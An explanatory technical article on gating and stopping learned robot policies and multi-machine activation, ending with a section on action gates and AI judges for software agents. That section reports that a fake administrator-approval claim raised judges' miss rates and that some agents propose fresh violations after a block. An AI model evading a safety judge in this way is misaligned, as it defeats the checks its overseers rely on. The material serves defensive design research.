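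The forwarder should measure how much time the permit has left with a timer that nobody can set back. It also needs a safe response when the permit expires. The bracket-picking arm can brake and hold its position, but a drone has to switch to the fallback controller.

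## Policies that compute their actions ahead of time

The factory's forwarder stops a policy by discarding commands that arrive after the gate closes. This works if each command is meant to be carried out immediately. But large robot policies often compute a second or more of motion in advance, so when the gate closes, the arm's software may already hold commands for later movements.

### Action chunks

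A robot arm that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, and large models take longer than that to run. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites 46 milliseconds for just the first stage of π0, a policy with 3 billion parameters, on a fast graphics card. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, needed at least 321 milliseconds even after other researchers had optimized it for speed.

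These policies therefore produce an *action chunk*, a sequence of future commands from one run of the model (one *inference*). A chunk of 50 actions at 50 Hz covers one second. In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk, stands still while the model computes the next one, and then moves again. These pauses slow the work and do not appear in the training data. *Asynchronous* execution avoids them by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

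Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes how LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, does this. A *policy server*, often a separate machine with a graphics card, runs the model. A *robot client* keeps a queue of actions and carries them out:

1. The client sends camera images and joint positions to the server.
2. While the server computes, the client works through its queue.
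3. The new chunk arrives on a separate thread. Where it overlaps with the remaining actions, the client replaces them or averages the two.
4. When the queue falls below a set fraction of a full chunk, the client sends the next observation.

With the SmolVLA policy, tasks took about half as long as with pauses, at a similar success rate.

### Actions that are out of date on arrival

If inference takes $\delta$ and the robot takes a command every $\Delta t$, the delay in steps is

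$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor.$$

With 100 milliseconds of delay and 20 milliseconds per step, $d = 5$. The first five actions of a new chunk were meant for moments that have already passed, so the client has to skip them. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, and each action is a target position 1 cm beyond the last, a client that doesn't skip them sends the arm to a point about 5 cm behind its current position, and the arm jerks backwards.

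Such delays are normal. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) gives example total delays of 108 milliseconds for a fixed robot and 139 for a mobile one. The model accounts for 97 milliseconds of each.

Skipping the expired actions corrects the timing, but the remaining actions in the chunk were computed from an old image. In *Revision, Not Restart* (2026), the robot skipped expired actions, and a two-step delay still lowered its success rate in simulation from 48.6 to 43.4 percent.

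Consecutive chunks can also conflict. One may go over an obstacle and the next under it, and their average would hit it. Black and colleagues' *real-time chunking* treats the first $d$ actions as fixed, because the robot will have carried them out by the time the new chunk is ready, and has the model fill in the rest so that the motion stays smooth. They tested it on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot down. With simple averaging, the same added delay made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

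This method takes extra computing time. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved the extra work into training, which reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The robot made espresso and built cardboard boxes with similar speed and success.

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared several methods on 40 simulated tasks with SmolVLA. The approximate success rates were:

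| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new chunk as it arrives | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time version, trained on delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| Small extra network that corrects each action from the latest image | 70% | 58% |

Twenty steps at 50 Hz take 0.4 seconds. Real-time chunking did much worse in Agouzoul's simulation than on the two-armed robot, but the two tests used different policies. Agouzoul's simulated arm also carried out all 50 actions of every chunk, so many of them were based on old images.

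Delay therefore affects what a check before activation can show. Agouzoul lists estimated delays for π0 that range from 3 milliseconds on a local data-centre processor to 273 milliseconds over a 4G connection to a slow cloud server. If the factory tests a policy on the local processor and runs it on the cloud server, it approves a system with a delay of zero steps but activates one with a delay of 13. The permit should list the files, name the server and set a maximum delay.

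A simulator can hide the problem by pausing its world while the policy computes. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) points out that the RoboTwin simulator does this, so a slow policy scores as well as a fast one. The paper modifies the simulator to release each result only after the delay.

Another approach is to speed up the part of the policy that produces actions. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) splits the policy into a slow part that interprets the scene, which takes about 319 milliseconds, and a fast part that computes actions in about 4.6 milliseconds from the latest available interpretation. An action computed only a few milliseconds ago can therefore be based on a much older scene, so a supervisor needs to know the age of both the action and the scene.

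### What remains when the gate closes

Suppose the gate is a flag that stops the client from requesting new chunks. If a full chunk has just arrived, the arm keeps moving for up to a second after the flag changes, and at 0.5 m/s it travels up to half a metre in that time.

A request already on its way when the gate closes can add to this. *vla.simd* (2026) distinguishes *time-aligned* execution, which skips expired actions, from *lagged* execution, which starts every chunk from its first action. If the client sent its last image just before the gate closed, a time-aligned arm can keep moving for one second, and a lagged arm for 1.1 seconds because its full second of motion starts only when the chunk arrives 0.1 seconds later.

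Commands can remain in several places:

| Place | What may be there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy server | A chunk that the model is still computing | Refusing the result when it arrives |
| Client's queue | Up to a second of actions | Emptying the queue |
| Network or middleware | Chunks and commands in transit, or waiting for an inactive ROS 2 node | Refusing them by age or activation number |
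| Motion controller | A stretch of motion it has already accepted | Cancelling that motion |
| Motor drive | The last target position or speed | Setting a new target, such as the measured position |

The motion controller's share can be the largest. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, a guide to running learned policies in MoveIt Pro, includes an example that commits 20 steps at a time, each lasting 0.1 seconds, or about two seconds of motion.

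If the factory puts its forwarder after the client's queue and passes on one action at a time, closing the forwarder blocks everything upstream and leaves only the drive's last target. If the forwarder instead passes whole chunks to a motion controller, closing it does not stop the chunks it has already sent.

### The first movement after activation

If the policy has been running on live images while the forwarder discarded its commands, then when the gate opens, the client's queue is full of actions computed beforehand. The client has to empty the queue, take a new image and wait for a new chunk, which takes at least another 100 milliseconds.

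Even a new image may not produce a new chunk, because LeRobot's server skips an observation if the joint positions are close to those in the last one it processed. An arm held behind a closed gate does not move, so the server could ignore an image showing that the cleaner has moved the bin. The client can mark an observation as one the server must process, and should do so for the first one after activation.

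Real-time chunking also assumes that the robot carries out the fixed actions at the start of each chunk, which is false while the gate is closed. The arm stands still while each new chunk continues a movement that exists only in the log, so the first target after activation may be some distance from the arm. MoveIt Pro avoids this by starting every run without a previous chunk. LeRobot's continuous recording mode, by contrast, keeps the chunk queue from one episode to the next, according to Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*.

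Control engineers have long had to deal with jumps when one controller takes over from another, for example when a plant operator switches a valve from manual to automatic. Their solution is *bumpless transfer*, which makes the new controller's first output equal to the old one's last. Consider a controller with output

$$u = Ke + I,$$

where $e$ is the current error, $K$ is a fixed gain and $I$ is a term that builds up from past errors. Suppose the operator has the valve at 30 percent, $K = 2$ and $e = 5$. If $I$ starts at zero, the valve jumps to 10 percent at the switch. If the controller sets $I = 30 - 2 \times 5 = 20$ just before the switch, its first output is also 30, and it then moves the valve gradually.

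A learned policy usually has no term like $I$ that an engineer can set. The closest equivalent may be to give real-time chunking a made-up previous chunk in which the arm stays where it is, so that the new chunk starts from rest. This needs testing, because a policy trained on recordings that begin with a pause might keep holding still, as most of Cowling's Diffusion Policy runs did. Mixing the policy's commands with a hold command over half a second softens the jump, but the mixture could move the arm along a path that neither command would have produced.

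A simpler method is to move the arm to a standard start pose with a conventional controller first. PickNik's example does this and also opens the gripper, to match the training data. The forwarder can then stay closed if the first target is more than, say, 1 cm from the gripper's measured position. PickNik's limit where chunks join is far looser, at 0.3 radians per joint. If the shoulder alone is off by that much, a gripper one metre away is off by about 30 cm. PickNik chose a loose limit because a tight one rejects the joins between chunks and stalls the robot, but the first movement from rest can have its own, stricter limit.

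A robot can start moving without a new activation. If a chunk is late, MoveIt Pro holds the robot still with the gate open, then resumes without warning when the chunk arrives. The images used to compute that chunk can be as old as the time limit for a policy call, which is ten seconds in the example. PickNik warns people never to treat a robot paused this way as safe to approach.

### Flushing, numbering and expiry

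Emptying, or *flushing*, the queue is the simplest way to deal with leftover commands. But an empty queue has no commands for stopping a moving arm, so the client has to replace the discarded actions with a braking movement. *ActFovea* (2026), a safety monitor for learned policies, can fill the rest of a chunk with hold commands while repeating the last gripper command, so the arm keeps its grip on whatever it is carrying.

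Flushing the queue also misses any chunk that arrives later. Suppose the technician closes the gate while the server is working on a request, flushes the queue and opens the gate again five seconds later. Because the network is slow, the old chunk arrives one second after the gate reopens. The flag is on, so the client accepts the chunk even though it is based on an image from before the stop.

An *activation number* prevents this. The supervisor raises the number each time it opens or closes the gate. The client attaches the current number to each observation, the server copies it onto the resulting chunk, and the forwarder rejects any command whose number is not current. In the example, the old chunk might carry number 7 when the current number is 9. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes this design for a navigation robot. A protective stop raises the version number, so late model responses and queued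 waypoints can no longer move the robot, although the model may continue computing.

The number has to identify the moment of observation, because if the client adds it when sending the command, an old action gets a new number. Every program along the path also has to preserve the number, which may mean changing message formats. Numbers must also never repeat. The controller program in XAIR, a system that checks industrial commands at the last moment, guarantees this only within a single run, according to *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). If a counter returns to 1 after a power cut, an old command numbered 1 becomes valid again. Storing the counter on disk or adding a random identifier for each start prevents this.

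Activation numbers don't help if a command gets stuck while the gate stays open, so each command also needs an *expiry time*. The forwarder's earlier rule, which rejects any command based on an image more than 200 milliseconds old, is too strict for chunks. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the first five actions in a chunk have expired, the next six pass, and the remaining 39 are too old by the time they are due, so the arm would need a new chunk every 120 milliseconds.

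A more practical approach is to give each action its own intended time, refuse it outside a narrow window around that time, and separately limit how far ahead a chunk may reach. With a lower limit, the arm responds faster to changes but is more likely to pause. In *When to Switch* (2026), a robot running at 30 Hz used chunks of ten actions, of which about three had expired on arrival. The other seven took slightly less time to run than the average policy call, so the robot paused at most calls.

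A forwarder whose clock is 80 milliseconds slow accepts commands up to 80 milliseconds after they expire. A stop command must never expire. XAIR exempts stop commands from its checks, but only if its configuration labels them as stops. An unlabelled stop command is checked like any other and could fail.

### Checking each point

Because an up-to-date command can still be dangerous, MoveIt Pro checks the points of each chunk against the joints' limits and for collisions before the chunk reaches the motion controller. During the run, it keeps checking the robot against its model of the surroundings and stops the robot if an object appears in the way. A separate check stops the robot if the measured contact force is too high.

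These checks catch faults that flushing and numbering cannot, but PickNik lists several gaps:

- A gripper on the standard gripper controller gets none of them. The software only keeps its target within its mechanical range, so the policy can open it while it is holding a bracket.
- The collision check covers only objects in the software's model of the scene.
- The limit check samples a fixed number of points, so a brief burst of excessive speed can fall between two of them.
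- The software reads the rules about permitted contact once, at the start of a run, and does not refresh them.

### A callback that is already running

A stop request can arrive while the policy's callback is in progress:

1. At 0 milliseconds, the callback finds the flag on and starts the model.
2. At 40 milliseconds, the supervisor turns the flag off and reports to the technician that the arm is inactive.
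3. At 100 milliseconds, the model finishes, and the callback sends its chunk.

Programmers call this a *race* because the result depends on which of two events happens first. A second check just before sending shortens the gap from 100 milliseconds to a few microseconds, but the flag can still change during that gap.

A *lock*, which only one thread can hold at a time, closes the gap. The callback takes the lock, compares the activation number, sends the chunk and releases the lock. The supervisor must hold the same lock to change the number. After the change, an earlier check can no longer lead to a command, though a chunk sent just before the change may still need flushing.

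The callback must not hold the lock while the model runs, or a stop would have to wait for the model to finish. The original real-time chunking algorithm from Black and colleagues avoids this by releasing its lock during inference and taking it again to install the new chunk. But it has no activation state, so it would install a chunk that arrived after a stop. An engineer who uses it behind a gate has to add the comparison where the algorithm installs the chunk.

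In ROS 2, a single-threaded node avoids the race because it runs one callback at a time, but a deactivation request then has to wait for the image callback to finish. With a model as slow as OpenVLA, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s could travel another 16 cm in that time. If the model hangs, the request is never processed. The forwarder therefore has to be able to close without waiting for the policy's process.

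MoveIt Pro separates stopping the robot from stopping the model. When someone halts a run, it immediately cancels the arm and gripper motions and discards any results that arrive later. If the model runs in the same process, the halt command returns only after the current inference finishes, so that a new run doesn't start while the old one is still using the model.

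## Activating many machines at once

Stopping and starting one arm involves one gate. Suppose the factory has a line of eight arms. The first sets brackets in trays, and the others take them out for drilling and packing. A new policy for the first arm packs the brackets more tightly, so the other seven need matching policies to find them. Any of the seven that keeps its old policy will close its gripper in the wrong places. The supervisor therefore needs either all eight arms to switch or none of them.

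### Two-phase commit

Databases that spread one transaction over several computers have the same problem, and most solve it with *two-phase commit*. As Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it, a coordinator first collects promises from the participants and then announces a decision. With the supervisor as coordinator, the eight arms would switch like this:

1. The supervisor asks every arm to prepare the new policy.
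2. Each arm loads the policy, runs its checks, saves the result to disk and reports that it is prepared. An arm that fails a check aborts instead.
3. If all eight reports arrive, the supervisor writes "commit" to its own disk. If one is missing when the time limit runs out, it writes "abort".
4. The supervisor sends out the decision, and each arm that receives "commit" opens its gate.

In Gray and Lamport's version, a participant starts the exchange by declaring itself prepared, which saves one message. If nothing fails, $N$ participants need $3N - 1$ messages, so eight arms need 23.

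The *prepared* state is a non-acting state. The arm has everything it needs, has reported that it can act, and waits for the coordinator's decision, much as Gray's cash machine holds the notes until the commit. An arm may abort at any time before it reports. Afterwards it has to follow the coordinator, because another arm may already have acted on a decision to commit.

A database can keep this promise through a crash because it has saved the data. Gray and Lamport assume that a failed computer simply stops, without acting incorrectly or losing its state. An arm can save its weights to disk, but it can't keep the bin in place. If the cleaner moves the bin after arm 1 has reported, arm 1 can check again when "commit" arrives and stay still if the check fails, but then the other seven arms run new policies without it. The second phase should therefore follow soon after the first, and each arm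 needs a safe way to pause if its neighbour doesn't start.

### When the coordinator fails

Suppose the supervisor's computer crashes after all eight arms have sent their reports. Arm 3 is prepared and has received no decision. The supervisor may have sent "commit" to arm 1 before the crash, so arm 3 can't safely abort. Or the supervisor may have decided to abort because arm 8's report was lost, so arm 3 can't safely activate either.

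Asking the other arms helps if one of them has received the decision. Easy Commit, a variant of the protocol, makes this more likely. Its participants forward the decision to all the others before acting on it, according to *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023). But if arm 1 goes offline together with the supervisor, it may hold the only copy, in which case the rest have to wait until someone repairs the supervisor. Braked arms only lose production during the wait, but a drone waiting in the air would use up its battery.

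*Three-phase commit* adds a round in which the participants acknowledge a planned commit before it takes effect. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) states that the decision after a crash is to commit if there are acknowledgements from all participants, and to abort otherwise. It describes two-phase commit as often preferable, with each participant being a group of computers that keeps working after losing a member. Google's Spanner database does this, according to *Consus* (2016).

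Gray and Lamport were sceptical of earlier protocols that appoint a new coordinator when the first one fails. They knew of none that gave a complete algorithm and proved that it met a clearly stated condition. A standard textbook, for example, did not explain what a participant should do if two computers both act as coordinator, which can happen if the first was slow but had not failed.

Their solution, *Paxos Commit*, uses $2F + 1$ coordinators and keeps working as long as $F + 1$ of them do, so a group of three supervisors can lose one. It never produces conflicting decisions, but it makes progress only while enough of the network responds in time, so it can't guarantee an answer by a given time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress if messages can take arbitrarily long and one computer may fail.

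### The two generals problem

Two-phase commit prevents one arm from committing while another aborts, but it does not make them act at the same moment. An arm that misses the "commit" message stays prepared while the others move. A short delay may not matter when the arms are handling trays, but if two arms are lifting a long panel, one at each end, the panel tips if only one lifts.

This is the *two generals problem*, which *A computer scientist looks at game theory* credits to a 1978 work by Gray. Two divisions of an army are on opposite sides of a valley and must attack together or not at all. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A proposes an attack at dawn. If the message arrives, A can't tell that it did, so General B sends a confirmation. B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, so A would have to confirm that too. Each delivered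 message adds at most one level of knowledge about the attack, as *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* explains.

Sending more messages doesn't help the generals coordinate. Suppose some exchange did work, and take the shortest one. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he has to attack either way. The exchange must work even if that message is lost, so the receiver has to attack without it too. The last message is therefore unnecessary and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the choice of the shortest. *Common knowledge revisited* presents Halpern and Moses's formal result that neither general ever attacks under any correct protocol.

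Engineers can settle for a high probability instead of certainty. If the network loses one message in a hundred at random, the chance of losing ten copies in a row is one in $10^{20}$. But a failed network switch would lose all ten copies. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that this probability is often hard to determine in the situations the problem models.

For the panel, a physical check is more useful than another message. Each arm can measure the load on its gripper and lower its end again if the other end isn't rising, so the panel tilts only slightly.

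### Agreed times and leases

The supervisor can send the decision in advance with a start time, such as 6:00:00, so that differences in when the messages arrive don't affect when the arms start. Without a start time, if "commit" reaches one arm 80 milliseconds before the other and the panel rises at 0.5 m/s, one end gets 4 cm ahead. With a start time and clocks that agree to within a millisecond, the difference is at most half a millimetre. Sending the message early also leaves time to resend it, or to send the technician to look at an arm that doesn't respond. But if arm 2 never confirms, the supervisor has to cancel arm 1's scheduled start, and the cancellation can get lost too.

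The factory's one-minute permits, which end unless the supervisor renews them, are a kind of *lease*. If arm 3 goes offline, the supervisor stops renewing its lease, waits for the minute to pass and can then treat the arm as stopped. The wait must also cover the arm's braking time and the difference between the two timers, since a timer that runs 0.01 percent slow is 6 milliseconds late after a minute. The arm should count the minute from when it requested the lease. If it counts from when the reply arrived, a slow network makes its lease end later than the supervisor expects.

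Leases limit how long a machine can act without a renewal, but they don't make two machines stop together. If a renewal reaches the arm at one end of the panel but not the arm at the other, one arm stops while the other keeps lifting. A time limit on the prepared state is also unsafe, because arm 3 could abort after a minute without a message when the supervisor has already sent arm 1 the command to commit.

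### The Nav2 lifecycle manager

A single robot has a smaller version of this problem, because its software has many nodes that depend on each other. In Nav2, the map server, the planner and the controller are managed nodes, according to ROS. The lifecycle manager takes an ordered list of nodes, configures them one after another, then activates them in the same order, and shuts them down in reverse.

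Activating several nodes together resembles two-phase commit, with "inactive" as the prepared state. But being inactive does not guarantee that a node can activate. Its activate callback can still fail, for instance because another program is using the motor connection. If the third of five nodes fails, the manager abandons the start-up and reports an error, but in the usual implementation it leaves the first two nodes active.

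The order of the list therefore matters for safety. If the arm driver is last, a failure in any other node keeps it from activating. The arm may already be moving when a collision monitor fails to start if the driver is first, the policy second and the monitor third.

Once the nodes are active, each one sends the manager regular heartbeats. If a node's heartbeats stop for four seconds, the usual default, the manager deactivates and resets every node on its list. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers two metres in that time, so the heartbeat can't replace a watchdog in the motor drive. A heartbeat also shows only that the node's process is running, not whether the policy inside it is computing safe commands.

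By default, the manager then waits for the failed node to come back and starts everything again. This is convenient for a mobile robot in a corridor, but it bypasses an activation gate because a restarted policy node reloads its weights and becomes active without new checks. Engineers who use the manager as a gate should turn this option off and test how the installed release handles a failed start.

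The manager is also a single coordinator. Biggs and Foote expect it to monitor the nodes and start recovery when one fails, but if the manager itself crashes, the active nodes stay active.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

A fleet can end up with mixed versions even when no coordinator fails. Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about 10 percent of the trading volume in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. Its order router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. SMARS received a customer's order, called the *parent*, and sent smaller *child* orders to the exchanges.

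On 1 August 2012, the router flooded the market with orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault had built up over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on the servers, where other code could still call it.
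2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on.
4. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the servers in stages. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.

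When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

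Power Peg had spent those nine years in something like a non-acting state, loaded in memory and callable, with only a flag holding it back. It was still dangerous because changes elsewhere had broken it and reusing the flag was enough to start it. A permit tied to the hash of the new code would have failed on the eighth server, which did not have that code. Two-phase commit would have helped only if a server had to match that hash to count as "prepared", because the eighth server was already running and ready for orders.

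Knight copied the new code to its servers in stages over several days, but the programme that used the code didn't begin until 1 August. The staged installation therefore provided no evidence of how the servers would handle the programme's orders. To provide that evidence, a staged rollout has to activate the code on a few machines and monitor what they do.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails warning of an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read these messages.

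The first attempt at a repair made the losses worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it while orders with the flag were still coming in, and those orders then activated Power Peg on these servers too. If Knight had first disconnected the router from the market, the rollback could not have done further damage. An independent check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could also have stopped the excess orders, but Knight had no such check. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders.

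Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery test after the market opened on Monday. Knight then added a check of the test data to its checklist for such tests and restricted the one system involved, but did not review its controls more widely.

### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, updated every machine with a bad file, whereas Knight had failed to update one machine. Cloudflare's software uses a machine-learned model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a *feature file*, which lists the traits it uses to make predictions. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

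On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed access permissions in the database behind the file. The query that builds the file did not specify which part of the database it meant, so it now returned duplicate entries. As Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day, the software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit. (The report also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so the number must have grown by more than that.)

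Cloudflare was running two versions of its *proxy*, the program that handles each request. The newer version crashed and returned error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked ordinary visitors. The second kind of failure would be harder to notice in a robot, because a constant zero can look like a valid command.

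The failures began at 11:20 according to the report's text and 11:28 according to its timeline. Most traffic was back by 14:30 and everything by 17:06. By these times, the main disruption lasted about three hours, although the company's later repair plan gives two hours and ten minutes.

The permission change was gradual, so for a while only some parts of the database produced bad files. Good and bad files alternated, and the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Making the change gradually did not protect the network, because each file went to every server.

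Cloudflare already released software in stages. A new version went to its own employees first, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free accounts, and the system could reverse it automatically. But Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan from December, explains that configuration changes skipped these stages and reached most servers within seconds. The feature file counted as configuration, although it could change the result for every request. The factory would make the same mistake if it tested new weights on one arm but sent new normalization statistics to all eight at once.

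### Repairs through 2026

A second outage came before the repairs were finished. On 5 December, engineers used the same instant system to turn off an internal testing tool. They had never used this off switch on that type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the outage affected websites accounting for 28 percent of the company's HTTP traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The code behind an off switch also lies dormant until someone uses it, so the factory should regularly close its gates during normal operation to confirm that they work.

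The repair work then caused its own outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new task meant to delete only the internet address ranges that customers had asked to remove. Its request left out a value, so the server returned all customer-owned ranges. The task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 ranges before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The rest were not withdrawn because the task worked through the ranges gradually. The tests had covered the steps a customer would take but not a task that made changes by itself, and the data in the test environment did not expose the fault.

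In May, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone releases most configuration changes in stages, monitors the network and reverses a change if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new feature file, it keeps the old one, or lets traffic through if it has no old one. Cloudflare predicts that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

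Keeping the last good file when a new one can't be read suits a website better than a robot. If a robot arm can't read its new camera calibration because the file is damaged, the old calibration may still work, but if the calibration changed because somebody moved the camera, the arm should stay still.

During the 2025 outages, the company's own security systems also blocked some engineers from the tools they needed. The company has since set up emergency backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees. The factory's supervisor needs a similar backup, because if it can close the gates only over the network and a faulty update breaks that network, the arms will keep running until their permits expire.

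### All at once or a few at a time

Two-phase commit activates every participant, while a staged rollout activates only some. The factory can use both if it has several separate lines. It installs the new policies on every line with the gates shut and compares the hashes on every arm. Then it activates one line of eight arms as a unit and leaves the other lines running their old policies.

A wrong spread that goes unnoticed for five minutes affects eight arms if one line has been switched, but 800 if 100 lines were switched at once. The old and new versions must also be able to run side by side, with separate flags and trays, because they will share the factory for days.

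The first line is evidence about the others only to the extent that they are alike. A day with 10,000 brackets and no drops puts that line's drop rate below 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. But if a fault appears only under the dim lights at the far end of the hall, the first line might never show it. So it makes sense to choose a second line that differs substantially from the first.

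## AI agents, action gates and tests that reached real systems

An AI agent that runs commands on a computer is also a learned controller, but nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. Unlike the factory arm, which takes seven joint speeds at a time, an agent can send an e-mail, transfer money, delete a file, or write and run a new program. Tests before activation will cover few of these possibilities, so designers often add a gate that checks each action just before it takes effect.

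### Sound and transparent gates

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what such a gate can guarantee. The main example is an assistant that sends e-mails and makes payments under three rules:

- It never e-mails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- Its payments to any one recipient never exceed a daily cap.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

For each proposed action, the gate takes into account what has already happened and then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

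A gate is *sound* if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it never blocks or changes the agent's proposals as long as they comply. Suppose the cap is 1,000 euros and the agent has already paid a supplier 600. A sound gate blocks a further 500 that day, and a transparent one lets a further 300 through. Ray calls a gate *effective* only if it has both properties, because a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

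The theory goes back to Schneider's 2000 work on enforceable security policies, which dealt with monitors that stop a program before it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite point in the sequence of actions. The cap is a safety property because a violation happens at the particular payment that exceeds it. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could always still arrive. Ray proves that a gate with perfect information can be effective for a safety property if its memory can track the rule, and that it cannot be effective for any other kind of rule. For the cap, it is enough to store a running total for each recipient and day.

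A system that holds output back, like the transactional tools for agents, could enforce the confirmation rule by delaying each payment until its confirmation arrives. Ray's gate has to decide about the payment before the confirmation arrives.

The proof also assumes that a blocked action has no outside effect. That is true of an unsent e-mail, but blocking a drone's next motor command changes its flight.

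### When the judge makes mistakes

Checking the cap takes only arithmetic. Whether an e-mail contains personal data is a matter of judgement, and the judge is often another AI model. Let $\beta$ be the share of violations that the judge misses and $q$ the share of proposals that are violations. If errors are independent and blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes later, the chance that at least one violation gets through in $H$ actions is

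$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H.$$

With $q = 1$ percent and $\beta = 5$ percent, this is about 5 percent for 100 actions and 39 percent for 1,000.

A stricter threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that the available information limits how good this trade-off can be, however the rules are combined. Improving on that limit requires more information or a judge that uses it better. In one test, Ray gave judges pairs of cases with the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized action as riskier in 97 percent of pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in 56 percent, barely better than guessing.

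Engineers can also calibrate the threshold on known violations. If this keeps the miss rate per action below $\delta/H$, the chance of an unsafe episode is at most $\delta$ on average, provided that violations in use resemble those in the calibration set. Ray tried calibration for single decisions with 23 judges and 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, every judge blocked everything, probably because the sample was too small. Half the data contains at most 18 harmful instructions, and the standard calculation adds one assumed miss, so even a perfect judge would have an estimated miss rate of at least 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent. With a target of 10 percent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the harmful instructions but blocked 78 percent of the harmless ones.

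Calibration fails if someone disguises the violations. When Ray added a short false claim of administrator approval to the text, eight of the 11 judges' miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### What an agent does after a block

Logs of an agent running without a gate don't show how it will behave with one. Ray describes two agents that behave identically until a gate blocks their first action. One then stops, and the other proposes a new violation. The two agents look identical in a shadow run, where the gate only records what it would have blocked.

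Ray therefore ran an agent 949 times under each of three conditions, with attackers trying to divert it from its task. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks to four, but it blocked 78 percent of all calls, and task success fell from 25 to 18 percent. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12 percent of calls and left task success almost unchanged, but 30 attacks still succeeded, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

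In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the gate with the larger judge stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate. Ray attributes those 22 successes to the agent's reaction to being blocked. That explanation depends on the agent behaving the same way whenever it repeats a task without a gate.

### Combining gates

Separate gates often check an agent's permissions, its budget and the data behind a decision. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) examines what happens when one of these gates corrects an action instead of blocking it.

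Suppose an agent orders 100 drill bits but misreads the unit price as 8 euros instead of 12. The permission gate allows orders up to 1,000 euros, calculates a total of 800 and approves. The data gate then corrects the price, and the order goes out at 1,200 euros. Each gate worked as designed, but the data gate changed the order after the permission gate had checked it.

Besanson's remedy is to make the corrections first and then rerun every gate on the corrected action. The proof that this works assumes that a second round of corrections would change nothing, and that nothing changes between the last check and the action. The second assumption, freshness, can fail when two agents share a budget, because each agent's order can pass the final check and the two together can still overspend the budget.

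The sequence of corrections also matters. Suppose the agent tries to buy 150 drill bits and a budget gate can reduce the quantity to fit 1,000 euros. If the budget gate runs before the data gate has corrected the price, it allows 125, which cost 1,500 euros at the correct price. If the data gate runs first, the budget gate allows 83, for 996 euros. Besanson compared the two sequences for 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, and the results differed in 86. Running every gate again would catch the 1,500-euro purchase, but the agent would end up with no drill bits instead of 83.

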